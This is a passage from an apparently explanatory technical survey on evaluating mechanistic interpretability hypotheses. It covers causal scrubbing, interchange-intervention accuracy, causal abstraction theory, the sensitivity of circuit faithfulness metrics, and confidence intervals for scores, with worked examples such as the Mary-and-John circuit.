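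Vague hypotheses are also less likely to score badly. A hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters allows only swaps that change nothing, so it always scores 100%. The score doesn't measure how much a hypothesis claims, so a detailed account that scores 88% may reflect more understanding than a rough one that scores 93%.

A lack of suitable inputs can have the same effect. If no other input in the dataset has the same value at a node, the algorithm can only replace the activation with itself, which leaves the claim about that node untested.

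### How the test differs from interchange-intervention accuracy

Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) compare the two tests in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*. Both involve swapping activations between inputs and examining the final output, but they differ in most other respects.

| | IIA | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the swap is made | Network and algorithm | Network only |
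| Permitted swaps | Any, including those that change a variable's value | Only those that leave every variable's value unchanged |
| What the output is compared with | The algorithm's prediction for that swap | The label, with the average loss then compared to the intact network's |
| Mixing of inputs | Limited by the network's graph | A separate input for each path |
| Computing time for one run | Proportional to the size of the graph | Can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis |

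Causal scrubbing does not use the algorithm's own answer, so it accepts some hypotheses that IIA rejects. Suppose somebody claims that the logic network outputs the opposite of y. This sorts the inputs into the same two groups as y, so scrubbing gives it 100%, but its IIA is 0% because every predicted answer is wrong. Another example is the hypothesis that everything matters. Jenner and colleagues describe a version in which each high-level node only stores the values that reach it, which scrubbing accepts and IIA does not.

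IIA can also miss other errors, at least when researchers swap one variable at a time, as they did in the early work. Jenner and colleagues constructed a network in which five components compute the same thing and the majority decides the output. Changing one component never changes the majority, so a false account of what the five components do can pass every test that swaps only one. Scrubbing resamples all five together and rejects the false account, as does IIA with simultaneous swaps. Even with simultaneous swaps, IIA may miss a false hypothesis that scrubbing would reject, because the separate copies in scrubbing's tree allow it to mix inputs in ways that no set of swaps in the original graph can, and the hypothesis may fail only on those mixtures.

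Neither test checks the intermediate values directly. A hypothesis can include an invented mechanism and still pass both tests, as long as the mechanism doesn't affect the output.

Jenner and colleagues expect the two methods to agree often in practice, and Jenner regards many of the differences as historical accidents. For example, researchers could keep the tree and the resampling but measure the error on each input separately, which would remove the cancellation.

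### Testing a hypothesis against an opponent's

Chan and colleagues doubt that any efficient test can reject every false explanation. They propose instead to let an opponent add details to a hypothesis. If the score then changes considerably, the original hypothesis left out something that matters.

The appendix illustrates the need for this with a guessing game. The network receives a number and has to give the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled version that the network can't compute. In EASY mode, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In HARD mode, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" scores 0 in either mode. The best strategy is to guess in EASY mode and answer "I don't know" in HARD mode, which averages 0.25 points if the two modes are equally common.

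Now suppose the hypothesis is that the network guesses in EASY mode but outputs the right answer in HARD mode. Scrubbing may replace a HARD input with any input that has the same output under this hypothesis. Half the time it draws another HARD input, and the network scores 0. The other half it draws an EASY input on which the network happens to guess the needed bit, and the network scores 10. The average for HARD inputs rises from 0 to 5, while the average for EASY inputs falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Overall, the scrubbed network averages about 2.6 points, about ten times the real network's average.

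An opponent can expose this by adding to the hypothesis the claim that the mode matters. Scrubbing must then replace HARD inputs only with HARD inputs, and the average drops back to 0.25.

The authors call this combination of two hypotheses a join, which permits a swap only if both hypotheses do. In the logic network, joining the true hypothesis to the rival raises the rival's score from 44% to 100%, while joining the rival to the true hypothesis leaves the true one at 100%. However, a rise by itself is weak evidence, because a join that forbids every swap also scores 100%. For the same reason, joining any rival to the hypothesis that everything matters leaves its score at 100%. Chan and colleagues had no settled way to reward specific claims, although they considered a budget that would limit how much randomness a hypothesis may remove.

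The scheme doesn't catch every cancellation either. In the example of the sum that is always 2 too high, the average error stays at 2 whatever the opponent adds, because the last number is still replaced by a higher one as often as by a lower one. The mistake is visible only in the individual errors.

A larger obstacle arises when the opponent describes the network with a different graph. Two hypotheses may rely on rewritings of the network that give identical outputs but share no nodes, and then there may be no way to combine their lists of permitted swaps. When Chan and colleagues published the method, the Alignment Research Center, whose ideas inspired the proposal, had worked on essentially this problem for some time without solving it.

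## What does it mean formally for a hypothesis to be approximately true of a network?

Interchange-intervention accuracy and loss recovered both measure how well an algorithm matches a network. The theory behind them first defines a perfect match, then adds ways to measure departures from it.

In this theory, the network and the algorithm are both causal models. The network's variables are its activations, and its weights determine its mechanisms, the rules that compute each variable from others. An intervention holds one or more variables at chosen values, overriding their mechanisms.

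### Exact transformation

Geiger and colleagues build on a definition that Rubenstein and colleagues proposed in 2017. It uses two maps:

- The state map τ translates a complete state of the network (the value of every variable in it) into a complete state of the algorithm.
- The intervention map ω translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm.

Let N_i be the network under intervention i, let H_ω(i) be the algorithm under the translated intervention, and let Solve give the state that a model ends up in. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if

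τ(Solve(N_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. The left side means that we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result. The right side means that we translate the intervention first and run the algorithm with it. Both must give the same state.

For example, the idealised logic network computes P = o1 AND o2 at one site and then outputs P OR o3. We run it on FTF and copy in the site's activation from TTF. The network outputs "true", and τ translates its state as o1 = F, o2 = T, o3 = F, P = T, y = T. If we translate first instead, ω turns the swap into "set P to T", and the algorithm computes y = T OR F = T. This gives the same five values, though IIA would compare only the output y.

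Both maps may leave out states or interventions that have no counterpart in the algorithm, but they must cover every state and intervention of the algorithm. The 2017 definition covered only interventions that fix whole variables. Geiger and colleagues extend it to interventions that change part of a value, such as one digit of a number. The extended definition therefore also applies to distributed alignment search, which changes a hidden vector only along a few directions.

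Exact transformation is a loose requirement in some ways. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) explain in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* that a convenient choice of input probabilities can hide a mismatch between the mechanisms. The state map can also be any function, however complicated, which may make a wrong hypothesis look right.

### Constructive abstraction

Constructive abstraction is stricter, because the state map has to come from an alignment, with a separate group Π_X of network variables and a translation function π_X for each variable X of the algorithm. The state map then works group by group:

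τ(v) = the values π_X(v_X) for all variables X of the algorithm,

where v is a state of the network and v_X is the part of it that belongs to Π_X.

The groups also determine the intervention map. An intervention on the network corresponds to "set X to x" if the network states it allows translate into exactly the algorithm states where X equals x. Suppose X counts how many of two neurons are on. Switching both on corresponds to setting X to 2. Switching on the first without intervening on the second means X could be 1 or 2, so it doesn't correspond to any intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if it is an exact transformation under these two maps.

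Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment combines three operations: ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values that the algorithm doesn't distinguish. They illustrate this with a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. It has three hidden neurons,

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1), h3 = x1 + x2,

and it outputs half their sum. For the inputs 5 and 3, the neurons are 2, 0 and 8, so the output is 5. To simplify the network, they ignore h3, merge h1 and h2, and reduce this pair to a flag that records whether x1 is the larger number. The resulting algorithm outputs x1 if the flag is on and x2 if it is off.

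This algorithm gives the right answer on every input, and the paper presents it as a constructive abstraction, but it fails when we intervene on the hidden neurons. If we run the network on the base input (3, 5) and copy in h1 and h2 from the source input (5, 3), it outputs (2 + 0 + 8) / 2 = 5. The same swap in the algorithm turns the flag on, so the algorithm outputs x1, which is 3. The outputs differ because h1 and h2 encode the size of the difference between x1 and x2, which the flag discards. An algorithm that stores |x1 − x2| instead of the flag matches the network on every swap of this kind.

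### Worst-case and expected error

Exact matches are rare outside constructed examples. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) illustrates this with a climate example. The detailed model has wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many places in the equatorial Pacific. The simple model has a single wind variable and a single temperature variable, one of whose values corresponds to El Niño. The simple model is informative, but its predictions only approximate the actual outcomes.

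To measure the gap, they choose a distance d between states of the high-level model and look for the largest discrepancy:

error = max over i and u of d( τ(N(u, i)), H(u, ω(i)) ),

where u is an input and i an intervention. (The full definition also chooses the most favourable match between the two models' inputs.) If the error is at most α, the algorithm is an α-approximate abstraction of the network. An error of zero means that the abstraction is exact.

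Beckers and colleagues also define three versions that use probabilities:

- The first averages the distance over inputs, then takes the worst intervention.
- The second also averages over the ways to carry out an intervention. Somebody could bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan won't do that, so this case should count for very little. In a network, many different activations may stand for "P is true", and some are more common than others. This version still takes the worst intervention on the high-level model.
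- The third uses the probability that the distance is at least some threshold β, which suits a researcher who is only worried about serious errors.

Which of two hypotheses scores better can depend on whether we measure worst-case or average error. Suppose a network adds one to a digit, with 9 wrapping around to 0, and stores the digit at a site where we can overwrite it. Hypothesis A is that the network adds one to every digit except 9, which stays 9. Hypothesis B is that it always outputs 5.

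Hypothesis A is wrong only for the digit 9, where it predicts 9 and the network outputs 0. Hypothesis B predicts the network's output correctly only for the digit 4.

| Measure over the ten digits | A: adds one, stops at 9 | B: always outputs 5 | Better hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 0.9 | 2.5 | A |
| Largest distance | 9 | 5 | B |
| Digits with a distance of 3 or more | 10% | 50% | A |
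| Digits with a distance of 6 or more | 10% | 0% | B |
| Exact matches | 90% | 10% | A |

A is clearly the better explanation of the network, since B leaves out the digit. But B scores better on the worst-case measure because its answers are never extreme.

Even the expected distance of Beckers and colleagues can favour either hypothesis, depending on how the digit is set. If the digit arrives as an input and nobody intervenes, the measure averages over the ten digits, and A has the smaller distance, 0.9 against 2.5 for B. If we write the digit into the site, each digit counts as a separate intervention, so the measure takes the worst of the ten, and B has the smaller distance, 5 against 9 for A.

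The comparison also depends on the distance function. If we measure distance around a wheel, where 9 and 0 are neighbours, A's largest error falls from 9 to 1 while B's is still 5, so A has both the lower average error and the lower largest error. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of distance function to the researcher because it depends on what the model is for.

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, want an error measure that doesn't depend on a chosen distance between outcomes. To choose a distance, they argue, a researcher would have to decide how much each high-level variable matters before knowing whether the variable is any good. And a researcher who already knows what the model is for could test how well it serves that purpose instead.

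### How errors add up

Researchers often simplify a network in stages, for example by first isolating a circuit and then describing it with an algorithm. Small errors at each stage do not guarantee a small error overall.

Beckers and colleagues show that the error bound depends on whether we simplify before or after translating the network into an algorithm. If an algorithm matches the network exactly and we replace it with a simpler one that differs from it by at most α, the total error is at most α. If we simplify the network first, a difference of α in its activations can become kα after translation, where k is the largest factor by which the state map magnifies a difference. This factor can be large because a tiny change in two nearly equal logits can switch the network's answer.

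There is a proof that, for any approximate constructive abstraction, the algorithm exactly matches another model with the same variables as the network but different mechanisms. The proof doesn't guarantee that this model is close to the real network, or that training could produce it.

Rischel and Weichwald consider it a basic requirement of an error measure that errors accumulate predictably. If simplifying M to M′ has error e, and simplifying M′ to M″ has error e′, then simplifying M directly to M″ should have error at most e + e′. The KL divergence, which the previous section mentioned as a way to compare a scrubbed network's outputs with the original's, does not meet this requirement.

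Their example has two air conditioners that affect the temperature of a room. Each has 100 settings, and the temperature scale also runs from 1 to 100. The first simplification removes the influence of one air conditioner, and the second removes the influence of the other. They then compare the models' predictions with both machines set to 100:

| Simplification | KL divergence | Error under Rischel and Weichwald's measure |
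|---|---|---|
| Remove the second air conditioner's influence | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Then remove the first one's influence | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Both together | 1.52 | 0.37 |
| Sum of the two separate errors | 0.61 | 0.42 |

The original model predicts a temperature above 1 in 39% of cases, and the final model does so in only 0.01%. We can't infer this gap from the two small KL divergences. Rischel and Weichwald construct cases in which both steps have a KL divergence as small as we like, but the combined divergence is as large as we like.

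Rischel and Weichwald's own measure uses the Jensen–Shannon distance. Suppose a fair coin flip decides which of two models produces a result, and we see the result but not the coin. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average amount of information, in bits, that the result gives us about the coin, and the distance is its square root. The distance is 0 if the two models give identical distributions and 1 if we can always tell from the result which model produced it. The error of an abstraction is the largest such distance over all interventions on the high-level model. Rischel and Weichwald prove that when two abstractions are composed, the error of the combined abstraction is at most the sum of their errors. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) also defines the overall error as the largest error over interventions.

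This measure is coarse for deterministic models. If the network and the algorithm each give a single answer, and each intervention on the algorithm has one counterpart in the network, then one wrong prediction gives the maximum error of 1. In the odometer example, hypotheses A and B would get the same score. The measure is more informative if we treat the network's output probabilities as a distribution, or if an intervention has several counterparts that we choose among at random.

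### The three free choices

Geiger and colleagues propose a general formula for approximate abstraction and leave three parts of it open:

score = S over i ~ P of [ Sim( τ(Solve(N_i)), Solve(H_ω(i)) ) ].

- **Sim** compares two states of the algorithm, one translated from the network and one that the algorithm predicts.
- **P** is a probability distribution over interventions, which determines the experiments that count and how much each one counts.
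- **S** is a statistic, such as the average, that turns the results into a single number.

Their example is a model that adds two whole numbers, with a high-level model that handles only multiples of ten. If we translate by rounding down to a multiple of ten, the first model's answer to 27 + 15 becomes 40, but the high-level model adds 20 and 10 and gets 30. The results differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. If Sim is the absolute difference and S is the average, the score is 4.5. If S is the maximum instead, the score is 10. A high score is bad here because Sim measures a distance, whereas a high IIA score is good.

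The measures described so far correspond to these choices:

| Measure | What it compares (Sim) | Which interventions (P) | Statistic (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 1 if the final answers match, 0 if not | Swaps between sampled base and source inputs | Average |
| Causal scrubbing, before rescaling | Loss after scrubbing minus loss before | Swaps that leave the value of every high-level variable unchanged | Average |
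| Worst-case error of Beckers and colleagues | A distance that the researcher chooses | All allowed interventions, on all inputs | Maximum |
| Error of Rischel and Weichwald | Jensen–Shannon distance between distributions of results | All interventions on the high-level model | Maximum |

IIA fits the formula directly. Geiger and colleagues also count causal scrubbing among the methods their framework covers, but fitting it in requires the low-level model to be the unrolled tree. Scrubbing's replacements never change the value of a high-level variable, so ω translates each one into setting that variable to the value it already has. The high-level prediction is therefore that nothing changes.

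Scrubbing also ignores the algorithm's own answer, so the high-level output has to be the intact network's loss on the reference input. The average difference is then L_scrubbed − L_network, and rescaling it gives

loss recovered = 1 − (L_scrubbed − L_network) / (L_random − L_network),

which is the formula from the previous section written another way.

Writing it this way shows that errors can cancel in causal scrubbing because Sim is a signed difference. If Sim were the absolute difference, the average for the network whose sums are always 2 too high would be 1 rather than 0, and the mistake would be visible.

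### Learned abstractions and categories

In the approaches above, a researcher proposes an algorithm and then tests it. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar study how to learn an algorithm from measurements of the low-level system. They assume that the system's variables influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors, and they prove that a model of these factors alone is an exact abstraction of the system. One low-level variable may belong to several factors, which constructive abstraction does not allow.

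A learned model will usually be only approximately right. Saulus and colleagues measure its error as a distance averaged over both interventions and inputs. They prove that a linear function of the training objective bounds this error if the learned mechanisms are Lipschitz, which means that a change in a mechanism's input changes its output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Better training therefore lowers the bound. But because the bound applies to an average, it allows large errors on rare interventions, and the theorem as stated doesn't give values for its constants.

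Without further assumptions, the learned factors are not the only ones possible, because we could split one factor into two without changing anything observable. We can rule this out by assuming that each factor has at least one variable that feeds into it alone and at least one that it alone influences. The connections between variables and factors are then unique, apart from the order of the factors. The values of the factors can still be relabelled, though under linear assumptions only their scale and zero point can change. In 13 sets of simulated experiments where the factors should in theory be recoverable up to such a change, the average correlation between learned and true factors was 0.83.

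Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, unify many of the existing definitions. They use category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them, to describe an abstraction as a relation between queries on one model and queries on another. For example, a query might be how the outputs depend on the inputs when we intervene on a certain variable. Translating the inputs and then answering the high-level query must give the same result as answering the low-level query and then translating the outputs. Exact transformation, constructive abstraction and the distributed version are all special cases.

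Lorenz and Tull also introduce a stronger relation, component-level abstraction, which requires that the two models respond alike to interventions and that each mechanism of the algorithm match some combination of the network's mechanisms. They leave open how often typical abstractions meet this condition. Their basic equation is exact, and they refer to Rischel and Weichwald for how bounds on errors combine.

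### Scores on different scales

The false rival hypothesis for the logic network, that the site holds o1 OR o3, shows how much the three choices matter. Its IIA was 69% over all swaps and 33% over those that change the network's answer, and it recovered 44% of the loss. If we replace the average in IIA with the minimum, its score is 0, because its predictions are wrong for some swaps. All four scores are for the same hypothesis and network, so a hypothesis with an IIA of 69% is not necessarily better than one that recovers 44% of the loss. Scores in real experiments can also depend heavily on such choices.

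Using the same formula for two hypotheses doesn't make their scores fully comparable. Each definition relates one algorithm to one network under one pair of maps. A second algorithm has its own maps, and an intervention that sets a variable in the first may have no counterpart in the second, so the two scores may be averages over different experiments. Even if the experiments are the same, the definitions compare each algorithm only with the network. To find where the algorithms disagree, a researcher has to compare their predictions for the same intervention.

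## How much does a score depend on the way it is measured?

A circuit without an algorithm attached is usually scored on faithfulness. As before, the network with every component ablated scores 0 and the intact network scores 1. Researchers again have to make the three choices that the theory leaves open, and they have made them so differently that the same circuit can get very different scores.

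### Why faithfulness can exceed 100%

A faithfulness score can exceed 100%. Suppose a network has a logit difference of 3 when intact and 0 when fully ablated. One head outside the circuit lowers the difference by 1, and nothing else outside the circuit has any effect. Running the circuit alone removes that head, so the difference rises to 4 and the faithfulness is 4/3, or 133%. GPT-2 small has heads that lower the logit difference in the Mary-and-John task by making the right answer less likely. The score can also be negative, if the circuit's logit difference is lower than the fully ablated network's.

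The score also depends on its zero point, which is the logit difference of the fully ablated network. The Mary-and-John circuit keeps 3.10 of the full network's logit difference of 3.56, which is 87% if the ablated network favours neither name. If the ablated network had a difference of −2 instead, because its activations came from prompts with the opposite answer, the score would be 5.10/5.56, or 92%. With a difference of +1, it would be 82%.

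### One circuit under many settings

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, gave an early systematic warning about such choices. They list six that a researcher has to make:

| Choice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Size of the components | Heads and MLP blocks, or single neurons |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
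| Replacement value | Zero, an average, noise, or the value on another input |
| Token positions | Treat all positions alike, or follow the positions named in the hypothesis |
| Direction | Damage a run on the clean prompt, or repair a run on the corrupted one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Then they rescored the Mary-and-John circuit. Wang and colleagues had got their 87% by ablating heads, following the token positions in their hypothesis, and using averages over about seven examples per sentence template. Miller and colleagues varied these settings and the way of averaging the results:

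| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of heads | Much higher |
| Insert values from another input instead of averages | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for heads |
| Treat all token positions alike | Lower |
| Take the ablation averages over more examples | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its edges and token positions, so ablating edges at those positions tests their claim most closely. The median score under that test was well over 100%. Researchers have since run a grid of settings on this task, and the results are relevant to whether different circuits are different mechanisms.

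The order of averaging and dividing matters because a percentage gives extra weight to prompts where the intact network's logit difference is small. Suppose the intact network has logit differences of 5 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 4 and 2. Both average 3, so the circuit scores 100% if the averages are taken first. The percentages for the separate prompts are 80% and 200%, which average 140%. On real prompts, where the intact network's difference can be close to zero, Miller and colleagues found a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so a circuit that matches the network on average may differ substantially from it on many individual prompts.

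Two other published circuits were sensitive to the settings. One performs the docstring task, which is to complete the descriptions of a Python function's arguments. Its score fell considerably when the team followed the token positions in the hypothesis. The other circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. The network is right about 33% of the time, the same as guessing, when everything is ablated to an average. It is right 0% of the time when everything is replaced by values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, because those values point to a wrong answer.

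The right circuit can depend on the ablation, even in a network whose mechanism is known. Tracr compiles a written program into the weights of a small transformer. One such program calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter "x", and one connection in the resulting network carries only the positions of the tokens. Setting that connection to zero removes the position information, so the circuit has to include it. But token positions are the same in every input, so replacing the connection's value with its value on another input changes nothing, and the circuit can leave the connection out.

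Earlier researchers had used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer when grading three automated search methods that replace activations with values from other inputs. All three appeared to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and graded all three against the other circuit, each method found it perfectly.

They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. If we want a circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 small predict a name next, zero ablation is suitable. If we take it for granted that the model will predict a name and want to know how it picks the right one, mean ablation is better.

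### Scoring circuits of every size

A larger circuit can usually keep more of the behaviour, so faithfulness also depends on size. Mueller and colleagues deal with this in *MIB* by scoring a search method rather than a single circuit. They have each method produce circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. They then calculate two areas:

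- **CPR** (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, which suits a researcher looking for components that help with the task.
- **CMD** (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Lower is better, which suits a researcher who wants to explain everything the network does, including what harms its performance.

CPR and CMD can rank methods differently. Suppose we measure faithfulness only at 0%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. Method A scores 0, 1, 1 and 1, and method B scores 0, 1.4, 1.4 and 1. Joining the points with straight lines gives A a CPR of 0.90 and B a CPR of 1.16, so B ranks higher. If we do the same with the distances from 1, A has a CMD of 0.10 and B has a CMD of 0.36, so A ranks higher.

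Large circuits dominate both areas because circuits with at least half the network take up half of the horizontal axis. Random circuits had a CMD of about 0.75 on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. The CMD would be exactly 0.75 if faithfulness stayed at 0 up to half the network and then rose in a straight line to 1.

*MIB* tests every method with the same replacement inputs, but a method's score still depends on the ablation used during the search. Edge attribution patching, a quick method that estimates the effect of all edges at once, had a CMD of 0.03 on this task when the search used the same kind of replacement as the test, and 0.29 when it used averages. In Gemma-2 2B, the figures were 0.06 and 0.25. Mueller and colleagues had expected this difference, because the first search resembles the test more closely.

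### Comparing a circuit with random ones

To get a reference point for scores like 87%, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues tested six circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). Two were compiled with Tracr, and researchers had found the other four in trained transformers: the Mary-and-John circuit, a docstring circuit, an induction circuit, and a greater-than circuit. The greater-than circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

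Three of their tests are strict:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full network should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs. The team allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the remaining network's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full network's.
- **Minimality.** Every edge should matter. The test compares the effect of removing an edge with the effect of removing one from a random path added to the circuit, which presumably does nothing useful.

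| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | unclear |
| Mary and John | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The docstring result is unclear because the main text counts it as a pass, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges were significant. The Mary-and-John circuit outperformed the full network on only 24% of inputs, so a few bad prompts don't explain its shortfall. The other three circuits outperformed the full network on 10% of inputs or fewer.

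In the first two tests, a pass is weaker evidence than a failure, since it only means the test didn't detect a difference. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests would miss a real difference.

Another, more flexible test compares the circuit's faithfulness with that of 100 random circuits. The circuit passes if there is good evidence that it beats at least 90% of all random circuits of that kind. At the usual 5% significance level, it has to beat at least 96 of the 100. The Mary-and-John and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the network's size, and the induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits with 30%.

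These circuits are far from arbitrary, but they contain unnecessary parts. The team could remove about 20% of the edges in the Mary-and-John circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

They also tried ablating circuits from the network. Oddly, for the Mary-and-John and greater-than tasks, ablating the circuit alone did more damage than ablating the whole network. This happened when they inserted values from a similar prompt with the key words changed, but not when they used zeros. They concluded that the damage from ablating a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit.

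### What the score is an average of

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, published in July 2026, treats scores like these as estimates of an average:

θ = E[ Y(X, I) ], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π.

A score has a definite meaning only if the researcher states the distribution of inputs D, the distribution of interventions Π, and how Y, the result of one test, is scored from 0 to 1. For interchange-intervention accuracy, Y is either 1 or 0 for each swap.

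An experiment by Asiaee shows how much Π matters. Asiaee trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and made smaller versions that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test takes two images and swaps each of the 256 kept units between them with probability p. The hypothesis is that a smaller version responds to these swaps as the original does.

| Way of shrinking the network | Agreement at p = 0.5 (about 128 swaps) | Agreement at p = 0.1 (about 26 swaps) |
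|---|---|---|
| Remove the units that vary least | 69% | 99% |
| Merge units | 56% | 98% |
| Remove random units | 52% | 95% |

The networks are the same in both columns, but the agreement seen under mild swaps does not hold under severe swaps.

The measure of agreement also mattered more under severe swaps. In another experiment at p = 0.5, fidelity was 67% when Asiaee counted matching answers and 58% when he used a version of the KL divergence capped at 1. At p = 0.2 and below, the measures gave statistically indistinguishable results.

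### How many tests are enough

An average over a sample will differ somewhat from θ. Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference: with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of n independent tests is within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of θ. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is 3.69. To know a score to within 5 percentage points, we need n ≥ 3.69 / (2 × 0.05²), which is 738 tests. To know it to within 1 point, we need 18,445. The 512 test pairs that Feucht and colleagues used for arithmetic give a margin of 6 points, so with samples of that size we couldn't use this bound to rank two hypotheses that scored 80% and 84%.

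The guarantee holds when we choose the sample size in advance and check the score once. Researchers often check the score as it comes in and stop when it looks good enough. Each check is another chance for the interval to miss θ, and stopping when the score looks good makes them more likely to report a lucky result.

A confidence sequence solves this. It gives an interval for every n, and the probability that any of them excludes θ is at most δ. One way to build it is to allow error probabilities of 6δ/(π²n²) at each n, which add up to δ over all n. This widens the interval, so after 1,000 tests the margin is 9.5 points instead of 4.3.

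Asiaee gets narrower intervals by using imaginary bets. For each candidate value of θ, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether the next result will be above or below that value. If the candidate is right, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, so we can reject the candidate if the gambler reaches 20. Suppose the candidate is 0.9 and every test comes out as 1. With the largest bet Asiaee allows, the money grows by 5% each time and passes 20 after 62 tests. When he tested a network against an identical copy, he needed 64 tests to establish a fidelity of at least 0.90 with bets, and 889 with the Hoeffding sequence.

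Selecting the best of many candidates also calls for wider intervals, because the winner's score is probably partly due to luck. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates and 1,000 tests each, this correction widens the ordinary Hoeffding margin from 4.3 to 5.8 points.

### Differences that may not be real

In the digit experiment at p = 0.5, merging units appeared to beat removing random ones by an estimated 3.3 points. Asiaee compared the two methods on the same images and swaps, which usually reduces noise. The Hoeffding margin was 6.7 points, so on that analysis the methods could be equally good. The betting margin was 1.6 points, small enough to support a difference.

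He also scored circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the Mary-and-John task, with 2,000 tests each:

| Heads in circuit | Score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 96.4% |
| 7 | 95.9% |
| 9 | 97.0% |
| 11 | 97.1% |
| 13 | 97.2% |

The Hoeffding margin was about 7 points, far larger than any difference in the table. The betting margin of about 0.5 points is small enough to distinguish the 13-head circuit from the 7-head one, but the intervals for 9, 11 and 13 heads overlap almost completely.

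Asiaee ran the network on a corrupted prompt and restored the circuit's heads to their values on the clean prompt, so these scores are not circuit faithfulness in the usual sense. The smallest circuit can probably score 96% with only three heads because those heads copy the name into the output and their clean activations already contain the results of earlier heads. Asiaee also limited each prompt's result to between 0% and 100%. A circuit that recovers 60% on half the prompts and 140% on the other half therefore scores 80% instead of 100%.

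### When two scores are comparable

Before using two scores to rank two hypotheses, a researcher should check that they share:

1. the network, the prompts and the definition of success;
2. the interventions, including the replacement values, the kind of component, the token positions, the direction and the number of swaps;
3. the scale, including the zero point, any cap and the order of averaging;
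4. for circuits, the size, or at least a common way of counting it.

The difference must also be larger than the uncertainty, ideally on the same sampled inputs and interventions.

The 13-head circuit's 97% can't be compared directly with the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for 26 heads, because the first score comes from repairing a corrupted run and has an upper limit, while the second comes from damaging a clean run and has no upper limit. Comparing the circuits requires scoring both again with the same procedure. Asiaee recommends using several intervention distributions, from weak to strong, which would also show whether the ranking depends on the choice of distribution.

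## Can a wrong hypothesis score close to 100%?

A wrong hypothesis can score close to 100% in more than one way. We have already seen hypotheses that score 100% because they claim almost nothing, and false ones that pass causal scrubbing because errors cancel. The hypotheses in this section are more worrying because they make specific claims about what a place in the network holds. Most of them score well because of the alignment, which researchers usually choose for its high IIA.

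### A subspace that works through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that distributed alignment search (DAS) can learn a direction that changes the answer as predicted, although the network doesn't normally use that direction. The learned direction is a mixture of two others:

- A **disconnected** direction differs between the two prompts, but no later layer reads it.
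- A **dormant** direction has the same value on both prompts, but would change the output if something moved it.

For example, suppose a network answers "true" or "false", and one component supplies the answer as m = 1 or m = −1. A second component outputs two numbers, x and y. The first always equals m, but no other component uses it. The second is 0 on every ordinary input. The network answers "true" if m + 2y is positive.

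Now take a base input with the answer "false", so that (x, y) = (−1, 0), and a source input with the answer "true", so that (x, y) = (1, 0). We copy different parts of the second component from source to base:

| What we copy | (x, y) after the swap | m + 2y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole component | (1, 0) | −1 | false |
| Only x | (1, 0) | −1 | false |
| Only y | (−1, 0) | −1 | false |
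| The part along the diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 | true |

In the last row, the swap changes x + y from −1 to 1 and leaves x − y at −1, so y becomes 1. The opposite swap turns "true" into "false" in the same way. The hypothesis that the diagonal holds the answer therefore has an IIA of 100%, while the hypothesis that the whole component holds it has an IIA of 50%. Testing on new pairs wouldn't lower the 100% score, because swapping the diagonal gives the predicted answer on every pair.

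Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the Mary-and-John task. DAS picked out a single direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although Wang and colleagues had concluded that this layer played a negligible role. Each MLP block in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden numbers and compresses them into 768, so it has at least 2,304 disconnected directions, which have no effect on its output.

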